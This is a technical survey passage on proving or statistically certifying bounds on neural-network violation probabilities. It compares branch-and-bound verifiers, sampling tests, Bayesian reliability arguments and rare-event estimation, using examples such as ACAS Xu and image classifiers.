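Developers have to show that a network meets its limit, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per encounter. A proof avoids the risk that an unlucky sample gives a wrong bound. The proof combines guaranteed bounds on the network's output, like those that non-probabilistic verifiers compute, with a calculation of how likely different sets of inputs are.

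Suppose the output bounds prove that the property holds for every input in a set S and fails for every input in a set V. The violation probability p then satisfies

Pr[V] ≤ p ≤ 1 − Pr[S].

Inputs outside both sets are undecided, and their total probability is the gap between the two bounds. The methods below differ mainly in how they find S and V. They all bound p per input, not per encounter or per hour.

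### One linear bound for the whole region

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) showed that the linear bounds from CROWN can also be used to bound the probability that a property holds. Wherever the linear lower bound a·x + d is positive, the output is positive too and the property holds, so the probability that a·x + d is positive is a lower bound on the probability that the property holds. Similarly, the probability that the linear upper bound is positive is an upper bound on that probability.

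For the small network introduced at the beginning, CROWN gives y ≥ −0.05(x₁ + x₂). The right-hand side is positive when x₁ + x₂ is negative, which is true for half of the square. This proves only that the output is safe with probability at least 0.5, although the true probability is 0.99875. The upper bound on this probability happens to be exact. A ReLU's output is never less than its input, so y ≤ 1.9 − x₁ − x₂, and the right-hand side is zero or negative exactly in the triangle of counterexamples. A single linear relaxation therefore shows that p is between 0.125% and 50%.

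With many inputs, the method benefits from random changes that partly cancel. Suppose the noise in each input is independent, symmetric and never larger than ε. If μ is the value of the linear bound at the original input, and μ is positive, Hoeffding's inequality gives

p ≤ exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖a‖₂²)),

where ‖a‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. To prove p ≤ 0.01%, μ must be at least 4.3 ε‖a‖₂. A non-probabilistic proof from the same linear bound requires μ to exceed ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. If all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit had coefficients of the same size, ‖a‖₁ would be 28 times ‖a‖₂, and the probabilistic proof would allow about 6.5 times as much noise.

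The measured gains are much smaller. The table shows the largest noise limit ε that PROVEN could certify for three fully connected ReLU networks, averaged over ten test images. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Network | No violation at all | p ≤ 0.01% | p ≤ 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 0.0582 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.0130 |
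| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 |

The last two columns are almost equal, so accepting a violation probability of 95% instead of 0.01% would barely increase the certified noise. The linear bounds limit it because they become looser as ε grows, especially in deep networks, and a better treatment of the probabilities cannot fix this. The extra calculation takes little compute, since it only adds a formula to a verification that CROWN performs anyway.

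Weng and colleagues describe the results in the third column as having "99.99% confidence", but 99.99% is a lower bound on the probability that the property holds, not a confidence level.

Their results for Gaussian noise are only approximate, because Gaussian noise has no maximum size and the linear bounds are valid only within ε of the original input. They therefore keep the standard deviation to at most ε/3, so that at least 99.7% of the values for a single pixel fall within ε. But if 784 pixels have independent noise with a standard deviation of exactly ε/3, all of them stay within ε in only about 12% of images. A strict proof would have to count the other images as undecided.

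### Splitting the input region into boxes

Linear bounds are tighter on smaller regions, so it helps to divide the region up. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, adapted the branch-and-bound approach of non-probabilistic verifiers. In terms of p, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with one box that contains the whole input region. At this point, the bounds on p are 0 and 1.
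2. Take the undecided boxes with the largest probabilities, and bound the output on each with CROWN.
3. If the property holds throughout a box, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound on p. If the property fails throughout, add the box's probability to the lower bound.
4. Cut each remaining box in two along one of the inputs, and put both halves on the list of undecided boxes.
5. Stop when the upper bound is at most p_max, which proves the claim, or when the lower bound exceeds p_max, which disproves it. Otherwise return to step 2.

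A non-probabilistic verifier can stop at the first counterexample, but this algorithm has to continue until it has measured enough of the region. It chooses where to cut by using interval arithmetic to quickly estimate how much each possible cut would improve the bounds.

For the small network, cutting boxes in half along x₁ and x₂ in turn soon isolates the bad corner. Seven cuts prove that p ≤ 0.78%, so the network meets a tolerated rate of 1% per input. After 19 cuts, p must lie between 0.07% and 0.24%. Showing that p exceeds 0.1% takes dozens more cuts, because the slanted edge of the triangle always runs through some of the boxes. If the tolerated rate were exactly 0.125%, the true value of p, the algorithm would never stop. The method's completeness proof therefore excludes cases where p equals the tolerated rate.

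The algorithm can also handle statements that combine several probabilities. Boetius and colleagues use it for a fairness condition that requires a disadvantaged group to receive a favourable decision at least 80% as often as an advantaged group. In safety analysis, it could bound the probability of a violation in one kind of situation, such as when another aircraft is close, provided the inputs describe the situation. This would suit a risk budget with a separate limit for each situation.

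Boetius and colleagues ran their tests on a desktop computer without a graphics processor:

- On tiny fairness networks with two or three inputs, the median time was 4 seconds. An earlier tool, FairSquare, took 44 seconds on the same problems and failed to solve four others within 15 minutes.
- On an ACAS Xu network, they varied two of the five inputs by up to 5% of their range and bounded the probability of each advisory. The average time was 21 seconds. The developers of SpaceScanner, another earlier tool, had reported 33 minutes for similar problems on faster hardware.
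- On networks that predict income from census data, they solved problems with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes. A problem with eight inputs, which have 2.4 billion possible combinations of values, took more than an hour.

The census networks had up to 10,000 neurons, and their size had little effect on the running time. This may not hold for harder tasks. The larger networks were no more accurate than the small ones, so their decision boundaries may have been just as simple.

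### Counting violations exactly

If there are finitely many possible inputs, all equally likely, finding p exactly means counting the counterexamples. In 2023 Luca Marzari and colleagues proved that this counting problem is #P-complete. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains problems of counting solutions, whereas NP contains problems of deciding whether a solution exists. In the 3-SAT encoding described earlier, each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one counterexample, so counting the counterexamples also counts the solutions. A fast way to count counterexamples would make ordinary verification fast too, because a count of zero means the property always holds.

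ProVe_SLR, a tool from Marzari's group, nevertheless computes exact counts for small networks. Boetius and colleagues compared its published results with their bounds for three ACAS Xu networks. The property restricts how the network scores the advice "clear of conflict", and the inputs are uniformly distributed over the range it covers.

| Network | Proved range for p after 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact p | Time for the exact count |
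|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.61%–2.26% | 1.12%–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4,9 | 0%–1.55% | 0.08%–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 1.55%–3.10% | 1.97%–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

Deciding whether a violation rate is tolerable rarely requires knowing the exact rate. If the tolerated rate is 1% per input, one minute is enough to show that network 5,8 exceeds it, and an hour is enough to determine whether the other two do. Computing the exact counts took at least four times as long on more powerful hardware.

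Sampling can be faster still. For network 4,9, the sampling tool ε-ProVe found an upper bound of 0.73% in 20 seconds, at a confidence level of 99.9%, while the proof method's bound was 1.55% after a minute. In a wider comparison, the proof method produced a tighter bound than ε-ProVe in less time in 13 of 36 cases.

These rates assume uniformly distributed inputs, so 2.2% is not the share of real encounters in which network 5,8 would break the property.

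### Splitting on neurons

Boxes fit a slanted boundary poorly. Splitting on a neuron's state can avoid this problem because the cut follows the network's own geometry. The small network has one ReLU, which gives two cases:

- The ReLU is off when x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.8, which has probability 0.995. The output is then always 0.1, so all of this probability is safe.
- The ReLU is on with probability 0.005, and the output is 1.9 − x₁ − x₂. Removing the triangle of counterexamples, which has probability 0.00125, leaves 0.00375.

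The total, 0.995 + 0.00375 = 0.99875, is the exact probability that the output is safe. One split on the neuron is enough to compute it exactly, which no finite number of boxes can do.

Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, extended this idea to networks with many layers. Their algorithm keeps a list of cases, each defined by the on/off states of some of the neurons:

1. For each new case, compute linear bounds on the output and on the input to every neuron.
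2. Use these bounds to calculate a lower and an upper bound on the probability that an input belongs to the case and gives a safe output.
3. Add up the lower bounds over all cases, and do the same for the upper bounds. Stop if the totals show whether p ≤ p_max.
4. Otherwise take the case with the widest gap, choose a neuron in it that could still be on or off, and replace the case with two new ones.

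The second step is harder than in the small network because a neuron in a later layer does not depend linearly on the inputs. The algorithm gets the lower bound by counting only inputs for which the linear bounds guarantee both the required neuron states and a safe output. It gets the upper bound by counting every input that the linear bounds do not rule out. The two bounds are equal when all the neurons in a case have a fixed state. A network has finitely many neurons, so the algorithm eventually finishes if it calculates the probabilities exactly.

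The choice of which neuron to split has a large effect on speed. One version works through the layers in order, so the linear bounds for the chosen neuron are always exact. This usually works best for fully connected networks. A second version does better on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and can have tens of thousands of neurons in a layer. It prefers neurons whose split should improve the output bound most, as long as their linear bounds are nearly exact.

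Wang and Tsiotras compared both versions of BaB-prob with PROVEN and with the box-splitting method of Boetius and colleagues. They added small Gaussian noise to the inputs, set a tolerated rate of 5% per perturbed input, and allowed two minutes per problem on a graphics processor. The table gives the percentage of problems each method settled. For BaB-prob, it gives the result of the better version.

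| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | Box splitting | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10 | 92 | 48 |
| Control tasks (Cersyve) | 2–5 | 0 | 92 | 100 |
| Text classifiers (SafeNLP) | 30 | 35 | 42 | 99.8 |
| MNIST, 6 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 20 | 10 | 93 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers with 32 channels | 3,072 | 3 | 0 | 33 |
| CIFAR-100, medium-sized models | 3,072 | 49 | 7 | 57 |

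Box splitting is competitive only when there are few inputs. BaB-prob has a large advantage on images, but each MNIST and CIFAR-10 problem was only to check whether the network would score one randomly chosen wrong label above the right one. Ruling out all nine wrong labels would be harder.

### Where sampling comes back in

Boetius and colleagues had considered neuron splitting and warned that it creates regions that take a lot of computation to integrate over. The probability of a box is easy to calculate when the inputs are independent, because it is the product of one factor per input. A case in BaB-prob is a region with many slanted sides, and its probability usually has no simple formula, even for Gaussian noise.

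Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimated every such probability from 100,000 random samples. The linear bounds on the network are still proved, but the bound on p is statistical. They calculated a confidence level for each result and report that it exceeded 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems solved. This calculation uses estimated probabilities in place of the true ones. It also does not account for the fact that the algorithm may keep checking until the confidence is high enough, so the stated levels are somewhat optimistic.

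Once a certificate depends on samples, simpler methods can compete with it. Running 180 random inputs through the network without a violation is enough to support p ≤ 5% at 99.99% confidence. The experiments are good evidence that neuron splitting needs fewer cases than box splitting when there are many inputs, but they do not show that BaB-prob gives a stronger certificate than direct testing. To give a stronger one, BaB-prob would need exact probabilities, or proved bounds on them, for regions with many sides.

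### Using samples to choose the boxes

Samples do no harm to a proof if they only decide where to look. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use them to find large boxes that lie entirely on one side of the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. They call such a box a probabilistic hull. Each round has four steps:

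1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability and run the network on random inputs from it.
2. If some outputs are safe and others unsafe, draw more inputs and keep mainly those whose outputs are close to the safety limit.
3. Fit a regression tree to these samples. A regression tree predicts a number by asking a series of questions such as "is x₁ below 0.9?", so its final branches divide the box into smaller boxes.
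4. Use CROWN to try to prove that each smaller box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Boxes that remain undecided go back on the list.

An unlucky sample leads to badly placed cuts and a longer running time, but it cannot make the final bounds wrong. In the small network, a tree with well-placed cuts might split at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.9. Every input with either coordinate below 0.9 is safe, so these two cuts would leave only a corner with probability 0.25%. Halving each box takes more than eight cuts to do as well.

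The experiments used Gaussian inputs. On nine ACAS Xu networks, the upper and lower bounds on p differed by 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points after 47 to 386 seconds on a graphics processor. This gap was narrower for all nine networks than with ProbStar, an earlier tool that tracks sets of inputs through each ReLU. Without parallel computing, the new method was 2 to 23 times faster. However, ProbStar's lower bound on p was never worse. For network 2-2, ProbStar proved that p is at least 2.0%, compared with 0.8% for the new method. The new method proved a better upper bound of 7.6%, compared with 10.7% for ProbStar. Both tools prove their bounds, so a user could run both and keep the better lower bound and the better upper bound.

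Li and colleagues also report that box splitting ran out of time after two hours on all nine networks. They tested a basic version that always cuts a box along its longest side, without the better choice of cuts in the full algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, so the result does not show how the two newest box methods compare. The network with the narrowest gap was the one Li and colleagues had used to choose the method's settings.

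The method also works with tanh, a smooth alternative to the ReLU. On tanh versions of the nine networks, it left gaps of 1.4 to 7.8 points. Basic box splitting left gaps of up to 23 points after half an hour.

A rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and five layers of 20 neurons was harder. The gap ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points, depending on the network and property, compared with 36 to 83 for ProbStar. A proof that leaves 65% of the probability undecided is of little use in a safety argument, even if it takes only 34 seconds.

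### A borderline case: sampled bounds inside the network

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use random samples to compute the bounds themselves. CROWN needs a range for the input to each neuron, and the guaranteed ranges are often too wide. In one example with two inputs and four hidden neurons, the output lies between −33 and 18.9, but CROWN can only guarantee a range of −42 to 24.3. Their method, PT-LiRPA, runs random inputs through the network and uses the smallest and largest values seen at each neuron. These ranges are never wider than the true ones, so the linear bounds usually become tighter.

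They may also be wrong. In the small network, the ReLU is on for only 0.5% of inputs, so 100 random inputs have a 61% chance of never turning it on. The method would then treat the ReLU as always off and conclude that y is 0.1 everywhere, which is false in the corner.

Marzari and colleagues account for such errors with two numbers, a coverage R and a confidence level ψ. For one neuron, n samples are enough if

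n ≥ ln(1 − ψ) / ln R.

With confidence ψ, at most a share 1 − R of inputs then falls outside the sampled range. (This formula covers only one end of the range, and covering both takes somewhat more samples.) To cover a whole network, the method divides the permitted errors among all its neurons. For 300 neurons, 99% confidence and 99% coverage, the corresponding formula requires about 309,000 samples per neuron. Direct testing would need only 459 inputs without a violation to support p ≤ 1% at the same confidence.

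They therefore aim for a stronger result by also bounding how far a sampled minimum can be from the true one. They do this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large and small values. Such a bound needs an assumption about how values behave near their extremes, because a finite sample cannot otherwise rule out a narrow region with much lower values.

With at least 99% confidence, PT-LiRPA certified noise limits up to 3.3 times as large as those from earlier probabilistic methods and up to 3.6 times as large as those from non-probabilistic verifiers. The second ratio compares a probabilistic guarantee with a proof, because an unlucky sample can make PT-LiRPA's conclusion wrong. PT-LiRPA is best classed as a sampling method, although most of its techniques come from formal proof. Its results on problems where ordinary verifiers time out can still be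 useful evidence, as long as a safety case does not present them as proofs.

### What limits these proofs

The number of inputs is the main limit on methods that use boxes. After many cuts, the undecided boxes are those that touch the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. If there are n inputs and these boxes have sides of length h, roughly 1/hⁿ⁻¹ boxes touch the boundary, and their total probability is proportional to h. Making the gap ten times narrower therefore takes about 10ⁿ⁻¹ times as many boxes. The factor is 10 for two inputs, 10,000 for five and 100 million for nine.

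The ACAS Xu results are broadly consistent with this estimate. For network 4,3, increasing the time from 10 seconds to an hour, a factor of 360, made the gap 4.4 times narrower, and 4.4⁴ is about 370. The gap narrowed more for the other two networks, by a factor of 5 for one and 16 for network 4,9, which has the fewest violations. A small set of violations usually has a small boundary, so a very low violation probability may be easier to prove than the estimate suggests. Inputs that hardly affect the output also make the problem easier.

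The input distribution must have a form that the method can handle. Box methods need a formula for the probability of a box. Such formulas exist for independent inputs, mixtures of simple distributions, and Bayesian networks, which describe how variables depend on one another. For correlated Gaussian inputs, a verifier can add a linear layer in front of the network to turn independent noise into correlated noise. No such formula exists for the images that a car's camera will record. A proof about a camera network therefore usually concerns artificial noise around one photograph, and extending it to real driving requires further evidence. Some methods allow for uncertainty about the distribution by using a probability box, which is a set of distributions.

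Distributions with unbounded tails can be a problem when the tolerated violation rate is low, because the network bounds cover only a limited region. Wang and Tsiotras computed their bounds for a region that contains 99.7% of the Gaussian noise. The other 0.3% matters little at a tolerated rate of 5%, but it would make a strict proof impossible at 0.1%. A larger region would leave out less of the noise but loosen the bounds on the network.

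Network size affects neuron splitting more directly, because each uncertain neuron can double the number of cases. With 32 channels per layer, BaB-prob settled 97% of the CIFAR-10 problems for networks with two convolutional layers and 33% for networks with four. Wang and Tsiotras also had to leave out some competition networks that contained unsupported operations or did not fit in memory.

Rounding errors in the calculated probabilities also become a problem at extremely low rates. Boetius and colleagues note that a practical tool must account for these errors, but their implementation does not. In single precision, a format common on graphics processors, the values just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. A program that calculates 1 − Pr[S] in this format cannot distinguish a violation probability of 10⁻⁹ from zero. To support such a rate, it would need to use more precise arithmetic and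 round every upper bound up.

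## What can sampling certify, and how small a failure rate can it show?

Proofs of a bound on the violation probability (p) become loose or slow as the number of inputs grows. With sampling, a collision avoidance network with five inputs and an image classifier with 150,000 need the same number of draws from the input distribution D for the same bound. However, the sampled bound holds only at a given confidence level, and the number of draws rises as the tolerated violation rate falls.

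### The zero-failure test

The simplest case is a sample without violations. If the draws are independent and each violates the property with probability p, then n draws contain no violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to α:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/α)/n.

At 99% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 4.6, so the engineer needs roughly 4.6/p_max draws. For ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini's *Software Reliability and Dependability* gives 4,600 demands without a failure for a tolerated rate of 10⁻³ per demand, and 46,000 for 10⁻⁴. A rate of 10⁻⁹ would require 4.6 billion. Raising the confidence has a smaller effect, since going from 99% to 99.99% only doubles the number of draws.

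Levy and Perl propose a different formula, Hoeffding's inequality, for certifying a rate of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence. They stress that a developer can use it to calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not carry out the calculation. Let p̂ be the share of violations in the sample. The inequality limits the chance that p exceeds p̂ by t or more to exp(−2nt²). Even if the sample contains no violations, t must be as small as p_max, which gives

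n = ln(1/α)/(2p_max²) = 4.6/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

The test based on Hoeffding's inequality requires 500 million times as many draws as the zero-failure test. At 1,000 draws a second, the zero-failure test would take 53 days and the Hoeffding test 73 million years. Hoeffding's inequality holds for averages of any quantities between 0 and 1, including ones that vary as much as coin flips, so it doesn't use the fact that rare violations vary far less.

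| Tolerated rate per input | Draws with no violation | Draws with one violation | Draws by Hoeffding, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,603 | 6,636 | 2.3 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 million | 6.6 million | 2.3 × 10¹² |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 6.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Levy and Perl concede that Hoeffding bounds are very conservative, and they warn that developers may have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. At 10⁻⁹, no model could pass, even a safe one. In their procedure, n is the number of photographs, each with its own set of random perturbations, so the developer of a braking system would need 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures of pedestrians.

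### When the sample contains violations

A zero-failure test often rejects networks that meet the requirement. The small network from the beginning has p = 0.125% per input, so it meets a tolerated rate of 0.2%. A zero-failure test for that rate needs 2,301 draws, which would contain about three violations on average, so the network would pass only about 6% of the time.

The Clopper–Pearson method, from 1934, extends the test to samples with violations. If n draws contain k violations, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer violations would occur with probability α:

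Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed over i from 0 to k.

With k = 0, this is the zero-failure test. When p is small, the 99% bound is about 6.6/n for one violation, 8.4/n for two, 13.1/n for five and 20.1/n for ten. Ten violations give a bound of about twice the observed rate, and the ratio approaches 1 as the counts grow. With 50,000 draws, the small network could have about 76 violations and still pass at 0.2%. It would average 62 or 63, so it would pass about 96% of the time. The same reasoning also gives a lower bound on a probability, which randomized smoothing certificates use.

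These formulas assume that the engineer fixes n before seeing any results. Suppose the engineer plans to accept a network if 4,603 draws produce no violation, but to continue to 6,636 draws if there is one violation and accept if there is no second. Each rule alone would accept a network with p = 0.1% in 1% of cases. Used together, they accept it in 1.6% of cases, because a network that fails the first test can still pass the second. Checking the results more often raises the error further. If p is just above the tolerated rate, an engineer willing to continue indefinitely will almost certainly see a misleading pass eventually.

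One correction is to divide α among the planned looks. With 0.5% for each of two looks, the first requires 5,296 draws without a violation, and the second requires about 7,430 draws with at most one violation. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, allows a decision after every draw and sets its thresholds to account for this. Stopping early to reject a network needs no correction, because a single violation already fails a zero-failure test.

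### Certifying that most inputs have no counterexample nearby

A draw can involve more than running the network on an input. In the method of Blohm and colleagues, each draw consists of sampling an input and searching for its nearest counterexample. This gives the distance to that counterexample and the network's confidence score for the input. The aim is to learn which distance is safe for each score. For a chosen distance and score, an exception is an input that scores at least that high but has a counterexample closer than that distance.

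If the engineer chose one distance and one score in advance, a zero-failure test would be enough. About 53,000 inputs without an exception would show, at 99.5% confidence, that exceptions have a probability below 10⁻⁴. Determining the safe distances from the data afterwards is more useful, but it requires a sample that works for every combination of distance and score at once. Such a sample, called an ε-net, contains at least one exception for every combination whose exceptions have a total probability of at least r. (This probability is the ε in the name, but we write it as r because ε already denotes the distance.) If the sample contains no exception for some combination, then its exceptions have a total probability below r.

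A random sample of s inputs is such a net with confidence 1 − α if

s ≥ (2/(r ln 2)) × (ln(1/α) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sr/8))).

The 2 in front of ln(2s) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexibly the sets of exceptions can separate points. It is 2 because two thresholds define each set. The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the number of its inputs. For r = 10⁻⁴ and α = 0.5%, s is 989,534, about 19 times the number needed for one combination chosen in advance. For r = 10⁻⁹, s would be about 170 billion, and each input would need its own search.

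The certificate concerns the share of exceptions among inputs that score above the threshold, so the method also divides r by a lower bound on the share of inputs that do. With r = 10⁻⁴ and a lower bound of 1%, fewer than 1% of inputs above the threshold are exceptions. The remaining 0.5% of the permitted error covers the chance that this lower bound is wrong, so the overall confidence level is 99%.

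Blohm and colleagues searched for counterexamples in two ways. They first used a PGD attack, which can miss the nearest counterexample and so overstate the safe distance. Its certificate therefore limits only the share of inputs with a counterexample that this attack would find. They also used auto_LiRPA, a bound propagation tool that proves there are no counterexamples within a given distance. It is slower, so they reduced the sample to 31,635 inputs and accepted a rate of 5% instead of 1%. They used it only for handwritten digits, on networks with up to 1.7 million parameters. The larger of these took about four hours per certificate. The largest network in the study, with 9.5 million parameters, was certified only with the attack.

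Blohm and colleagues then checked the certificates against 10,000 separate test images. In 230 runs on 40 networks, 211 certificates agreed with the test images at every score. With auto_LiRPA 78 of 80 agreed, and with the attack 133 of 150 did. At a confidence level of 99%, one would expect two or three disagreements, but there were 19. Blohm and colleagues attribute most of the excess to their samples, which were validation images with added Gaussian noise instead of fresh images from the same source as the test set. Five of the six disagreements for one digit network came from a single set of validation images. The worst violation rates were 1.65% and 1.7%, slightly above the 1% limit.

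### How long would a test for 10⁻⁹ take?

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli asked how small a failure rate testing can show for ordinary aircraft software. They considered a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, or one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. The table shows how long engineers would wait, on average, for the first failure.

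| Copies under test | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is too little evidence to tell good systems from bad ones. To distinguish this system from one that fails ten times as often, with test error rates of about 5% and 1%, engineers would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

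Repairing faults during the test doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which testers removed faults from six programs one at a time. In one program, the failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They assumed that each later repair would continue the trend by cutting the failure rate to about a quarter. The program would then need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of these faults would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

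If independently written programs also failed independently, a majority vote among three that each fail on one input in a million would be wrong on about three inputs in 10¹². But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing for rare joint failures is as hard as testing the whole system. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure.

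These results assume that testing runs at about the speed of real use, but a small neural network can run much faster. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters and needs some 26,000 arithmetic operations per input. A graphics processor that sustained ten trillion operations a second could, in principle, run 4.6 billion inputs in 12 seconds. The same test would take over five months for VGG-16, which needs about 31 billion operations per image. Sampling can therefore feasibly show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per input when a computer can generate the inputs and check the outputs automatically. If the network runs ten times a second and every violation counts as a failure, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires 1.7 × 10¹⁴ inputs, which would take about five days of computing for the small network and 16,000 years for VGG-16.

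Butler and Finelli considered such accelerated testing and calculated that it would take only 16 days for a system that receives one input a month and needs a tenth of a second to test each one. They thought it of little use for flight control, partly because checking that each answer is correct often takes longer than running the program. For networks, obtaining the inputs is usually the larger obstacle. Random noise around a photograph is easy to generate, but testing for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ in real traffic requires billions of independent, realistic situations.

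The braking network described earlier is allowed to fail in at most 10⁻⁴ of encounters with pedestrians. Showing this at 99% confidence takes 46,000 encounters without a failure. At 0.1 encounters per hour, that is 460,000 hours of driving, which 500 test cars could complete in under a year if each drove 1,000 hours a year. Showing a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁷ for the complete braking function, without assuming that the backup fails independently, would take 460 million hours.

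Fleets in service do accumulate such evidence. Littlewood and Strigini cite an analysis of FAA records that tentatively estimated the failure rates of some avionics software at between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸. This evidence was available only after people had flown with the software for years. It also applied only to unchanged software, so a predecessor's record would not establish the failure rate of a retrained network.

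### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before testing it, and Bayesian inference can use this knowledge. It starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each value of p is before the test, and updates it with the results. But nobody can justify a complete prior for p, and the prior's shape near zero largely determines the answer.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only the beliefs for which there is good evidence and then uses the least favourable prior that fits them. As Salako explains, no other prior consistent with the stated beliefs gives lower confidence. Suppose the assessor is certain to degree θ that p is at most b₀, and wants to show that p is at most a larger value b. The least favourable prior puts all of θ at b₀ and the rest just above b. After n tests without a failure, the confidence that p ≤ b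 is

θ(1 − b₀)ⁿ / [θ(1 − b₀)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With b = 10⁻³ and b₀ = 10⁻⁴, an assessor who starts out 90% sure reaches 99% confidence after about 2,660 tests, instead of the 4,603 in the zero-failure test. One who starts out 50% sure needs about 5,100, so weak prior evidence can require more tests than no prior evidence. The two kinds of confidence are not the same, because the Bayesian figure is a degree of belief about this particular system. The proportional saving is similar at lower rates, but with b = 10⁻⁹ and b₀ = 10⁻¹⁰, the assessor who is 90% sure still needs 2.7 billion tests.

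Prior evidence is more useful for predicting a limited period of future use. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest possible probability that a system will handle the next m demands without failure. Their result has a simple form when the assessor believes with probability θ that the system never fails and has no other prior belief. After n demands without a failure, the probability of surviving another n is at least

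2√θ / (1 + √θ).

The probability of surviving as many further demands as in the test is at least 83% for θ = 0.5, 97.4% for θ = 0.9 and 99.7% for θ = 0.99, whatever the value of n. For θ = 0.9, the probability of surviving ten times as many is at least 92.7%.

A non-probabilistic certificate could justify a high θ if the main remaining doubt is a bug in the verifier. If a network has counterexamples that could occur in use, p cannot be 0, but the assessor can instead believe with probability θ that p is at most some tiny b₀. This multiplies the result by (1 − b₀)ⁿ, which is close to 1 when n is much smaller than 1/b₀. The method thus relies less on testing and more on the evidence for the belief, which somebody has to defend. Salako and Muhammad also point out that the least favourable prior depends on the claim, the data and the statistical model, so a prior that is cautious for one claim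 may be optimistic for another.

The model matters most when tests are not independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* shows that with weak prior evidence, more successful runs can lower the assessor's confidence. A long run of successes may mean that the system is reliable, but it may also mean that successive tests are so similar that the later ones add almost no evidence. A conservative assessor has to allow for the second explanation.

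### Estimating rare events in stages

If violations are too rare to appear in a plain sample, an engineer can approach them in stages. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a method called adaptive multilevel splitting for this purpose. It needs a function s(x) that measures how close an input is to violating the property, with s(x) ≥ 0 for a violation. For a classifier, s can be the score of the best wrong label minus the score of the right one. The method works as follows:

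1. Draw N inputs from D and compute s for each.
2. Find the level that a fixed share of the inputs reach, such as the top 10%.
3. Discard the other inputs and copy the survivors until there are N again.
4. Move each copy through many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level. This spreads the copies over the part of D above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches 0, then multiply the shares from all the rounds.

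If each round keeps 10% of its inputs, nine rounds reach a probability of 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 inputs and 100 steps per round, this takes fewer than a million runs of the network. If the inputs in each round were independent, the typical error would be about 28% of p. Plain random sampling would need about 12 billion draws for the same accuracy. The method also returns violations, and each one proves that the property does not hold everywhere.

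The result is an estimate, not an upper bound with a confidence level. After a limited number of steps, the copies still resemble the survivors they came from, so if the worst inputs in the first round all lie in one part of the region, later rounds may never reach violations elsewhere. The output does not show whether this has happened. The problem is greatest for an isolated pocket of counterexamples in an otherwise safe area, because s gives little indication that the pocket is there.

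When there are no violations, the level never reaches 0, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. They note that the final estimate would certainly have been below this minimum, but p itself could still be higher. They describe the result in such cases as only statistical evidence that no violation exists.

The method fails in another way on the small network, whose output is exactly 0.1 on 99.5% of the square. The top 10% of inputs nearly always includes some from this flat area, so the first level is set at a value that every input already reaches. The estimate then stays at 1, and the published algorithm would never stop. Larger networks rarely have perfectly flat outputs, but the example shows that the method depends on s rising gradually towards the violations.

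In 2021 Karim Tit, Teddy Furon and Mathias Rousset turned a similar splitting procedure into a test of whether p is below a critical level, with error guarantees for finite samples. Guarantees for splitting methods generally assume independent inputs at each level, which random steps only approximate. A safety case that uses such a result would need separate evidence that the steps mixed the inputs well enough.

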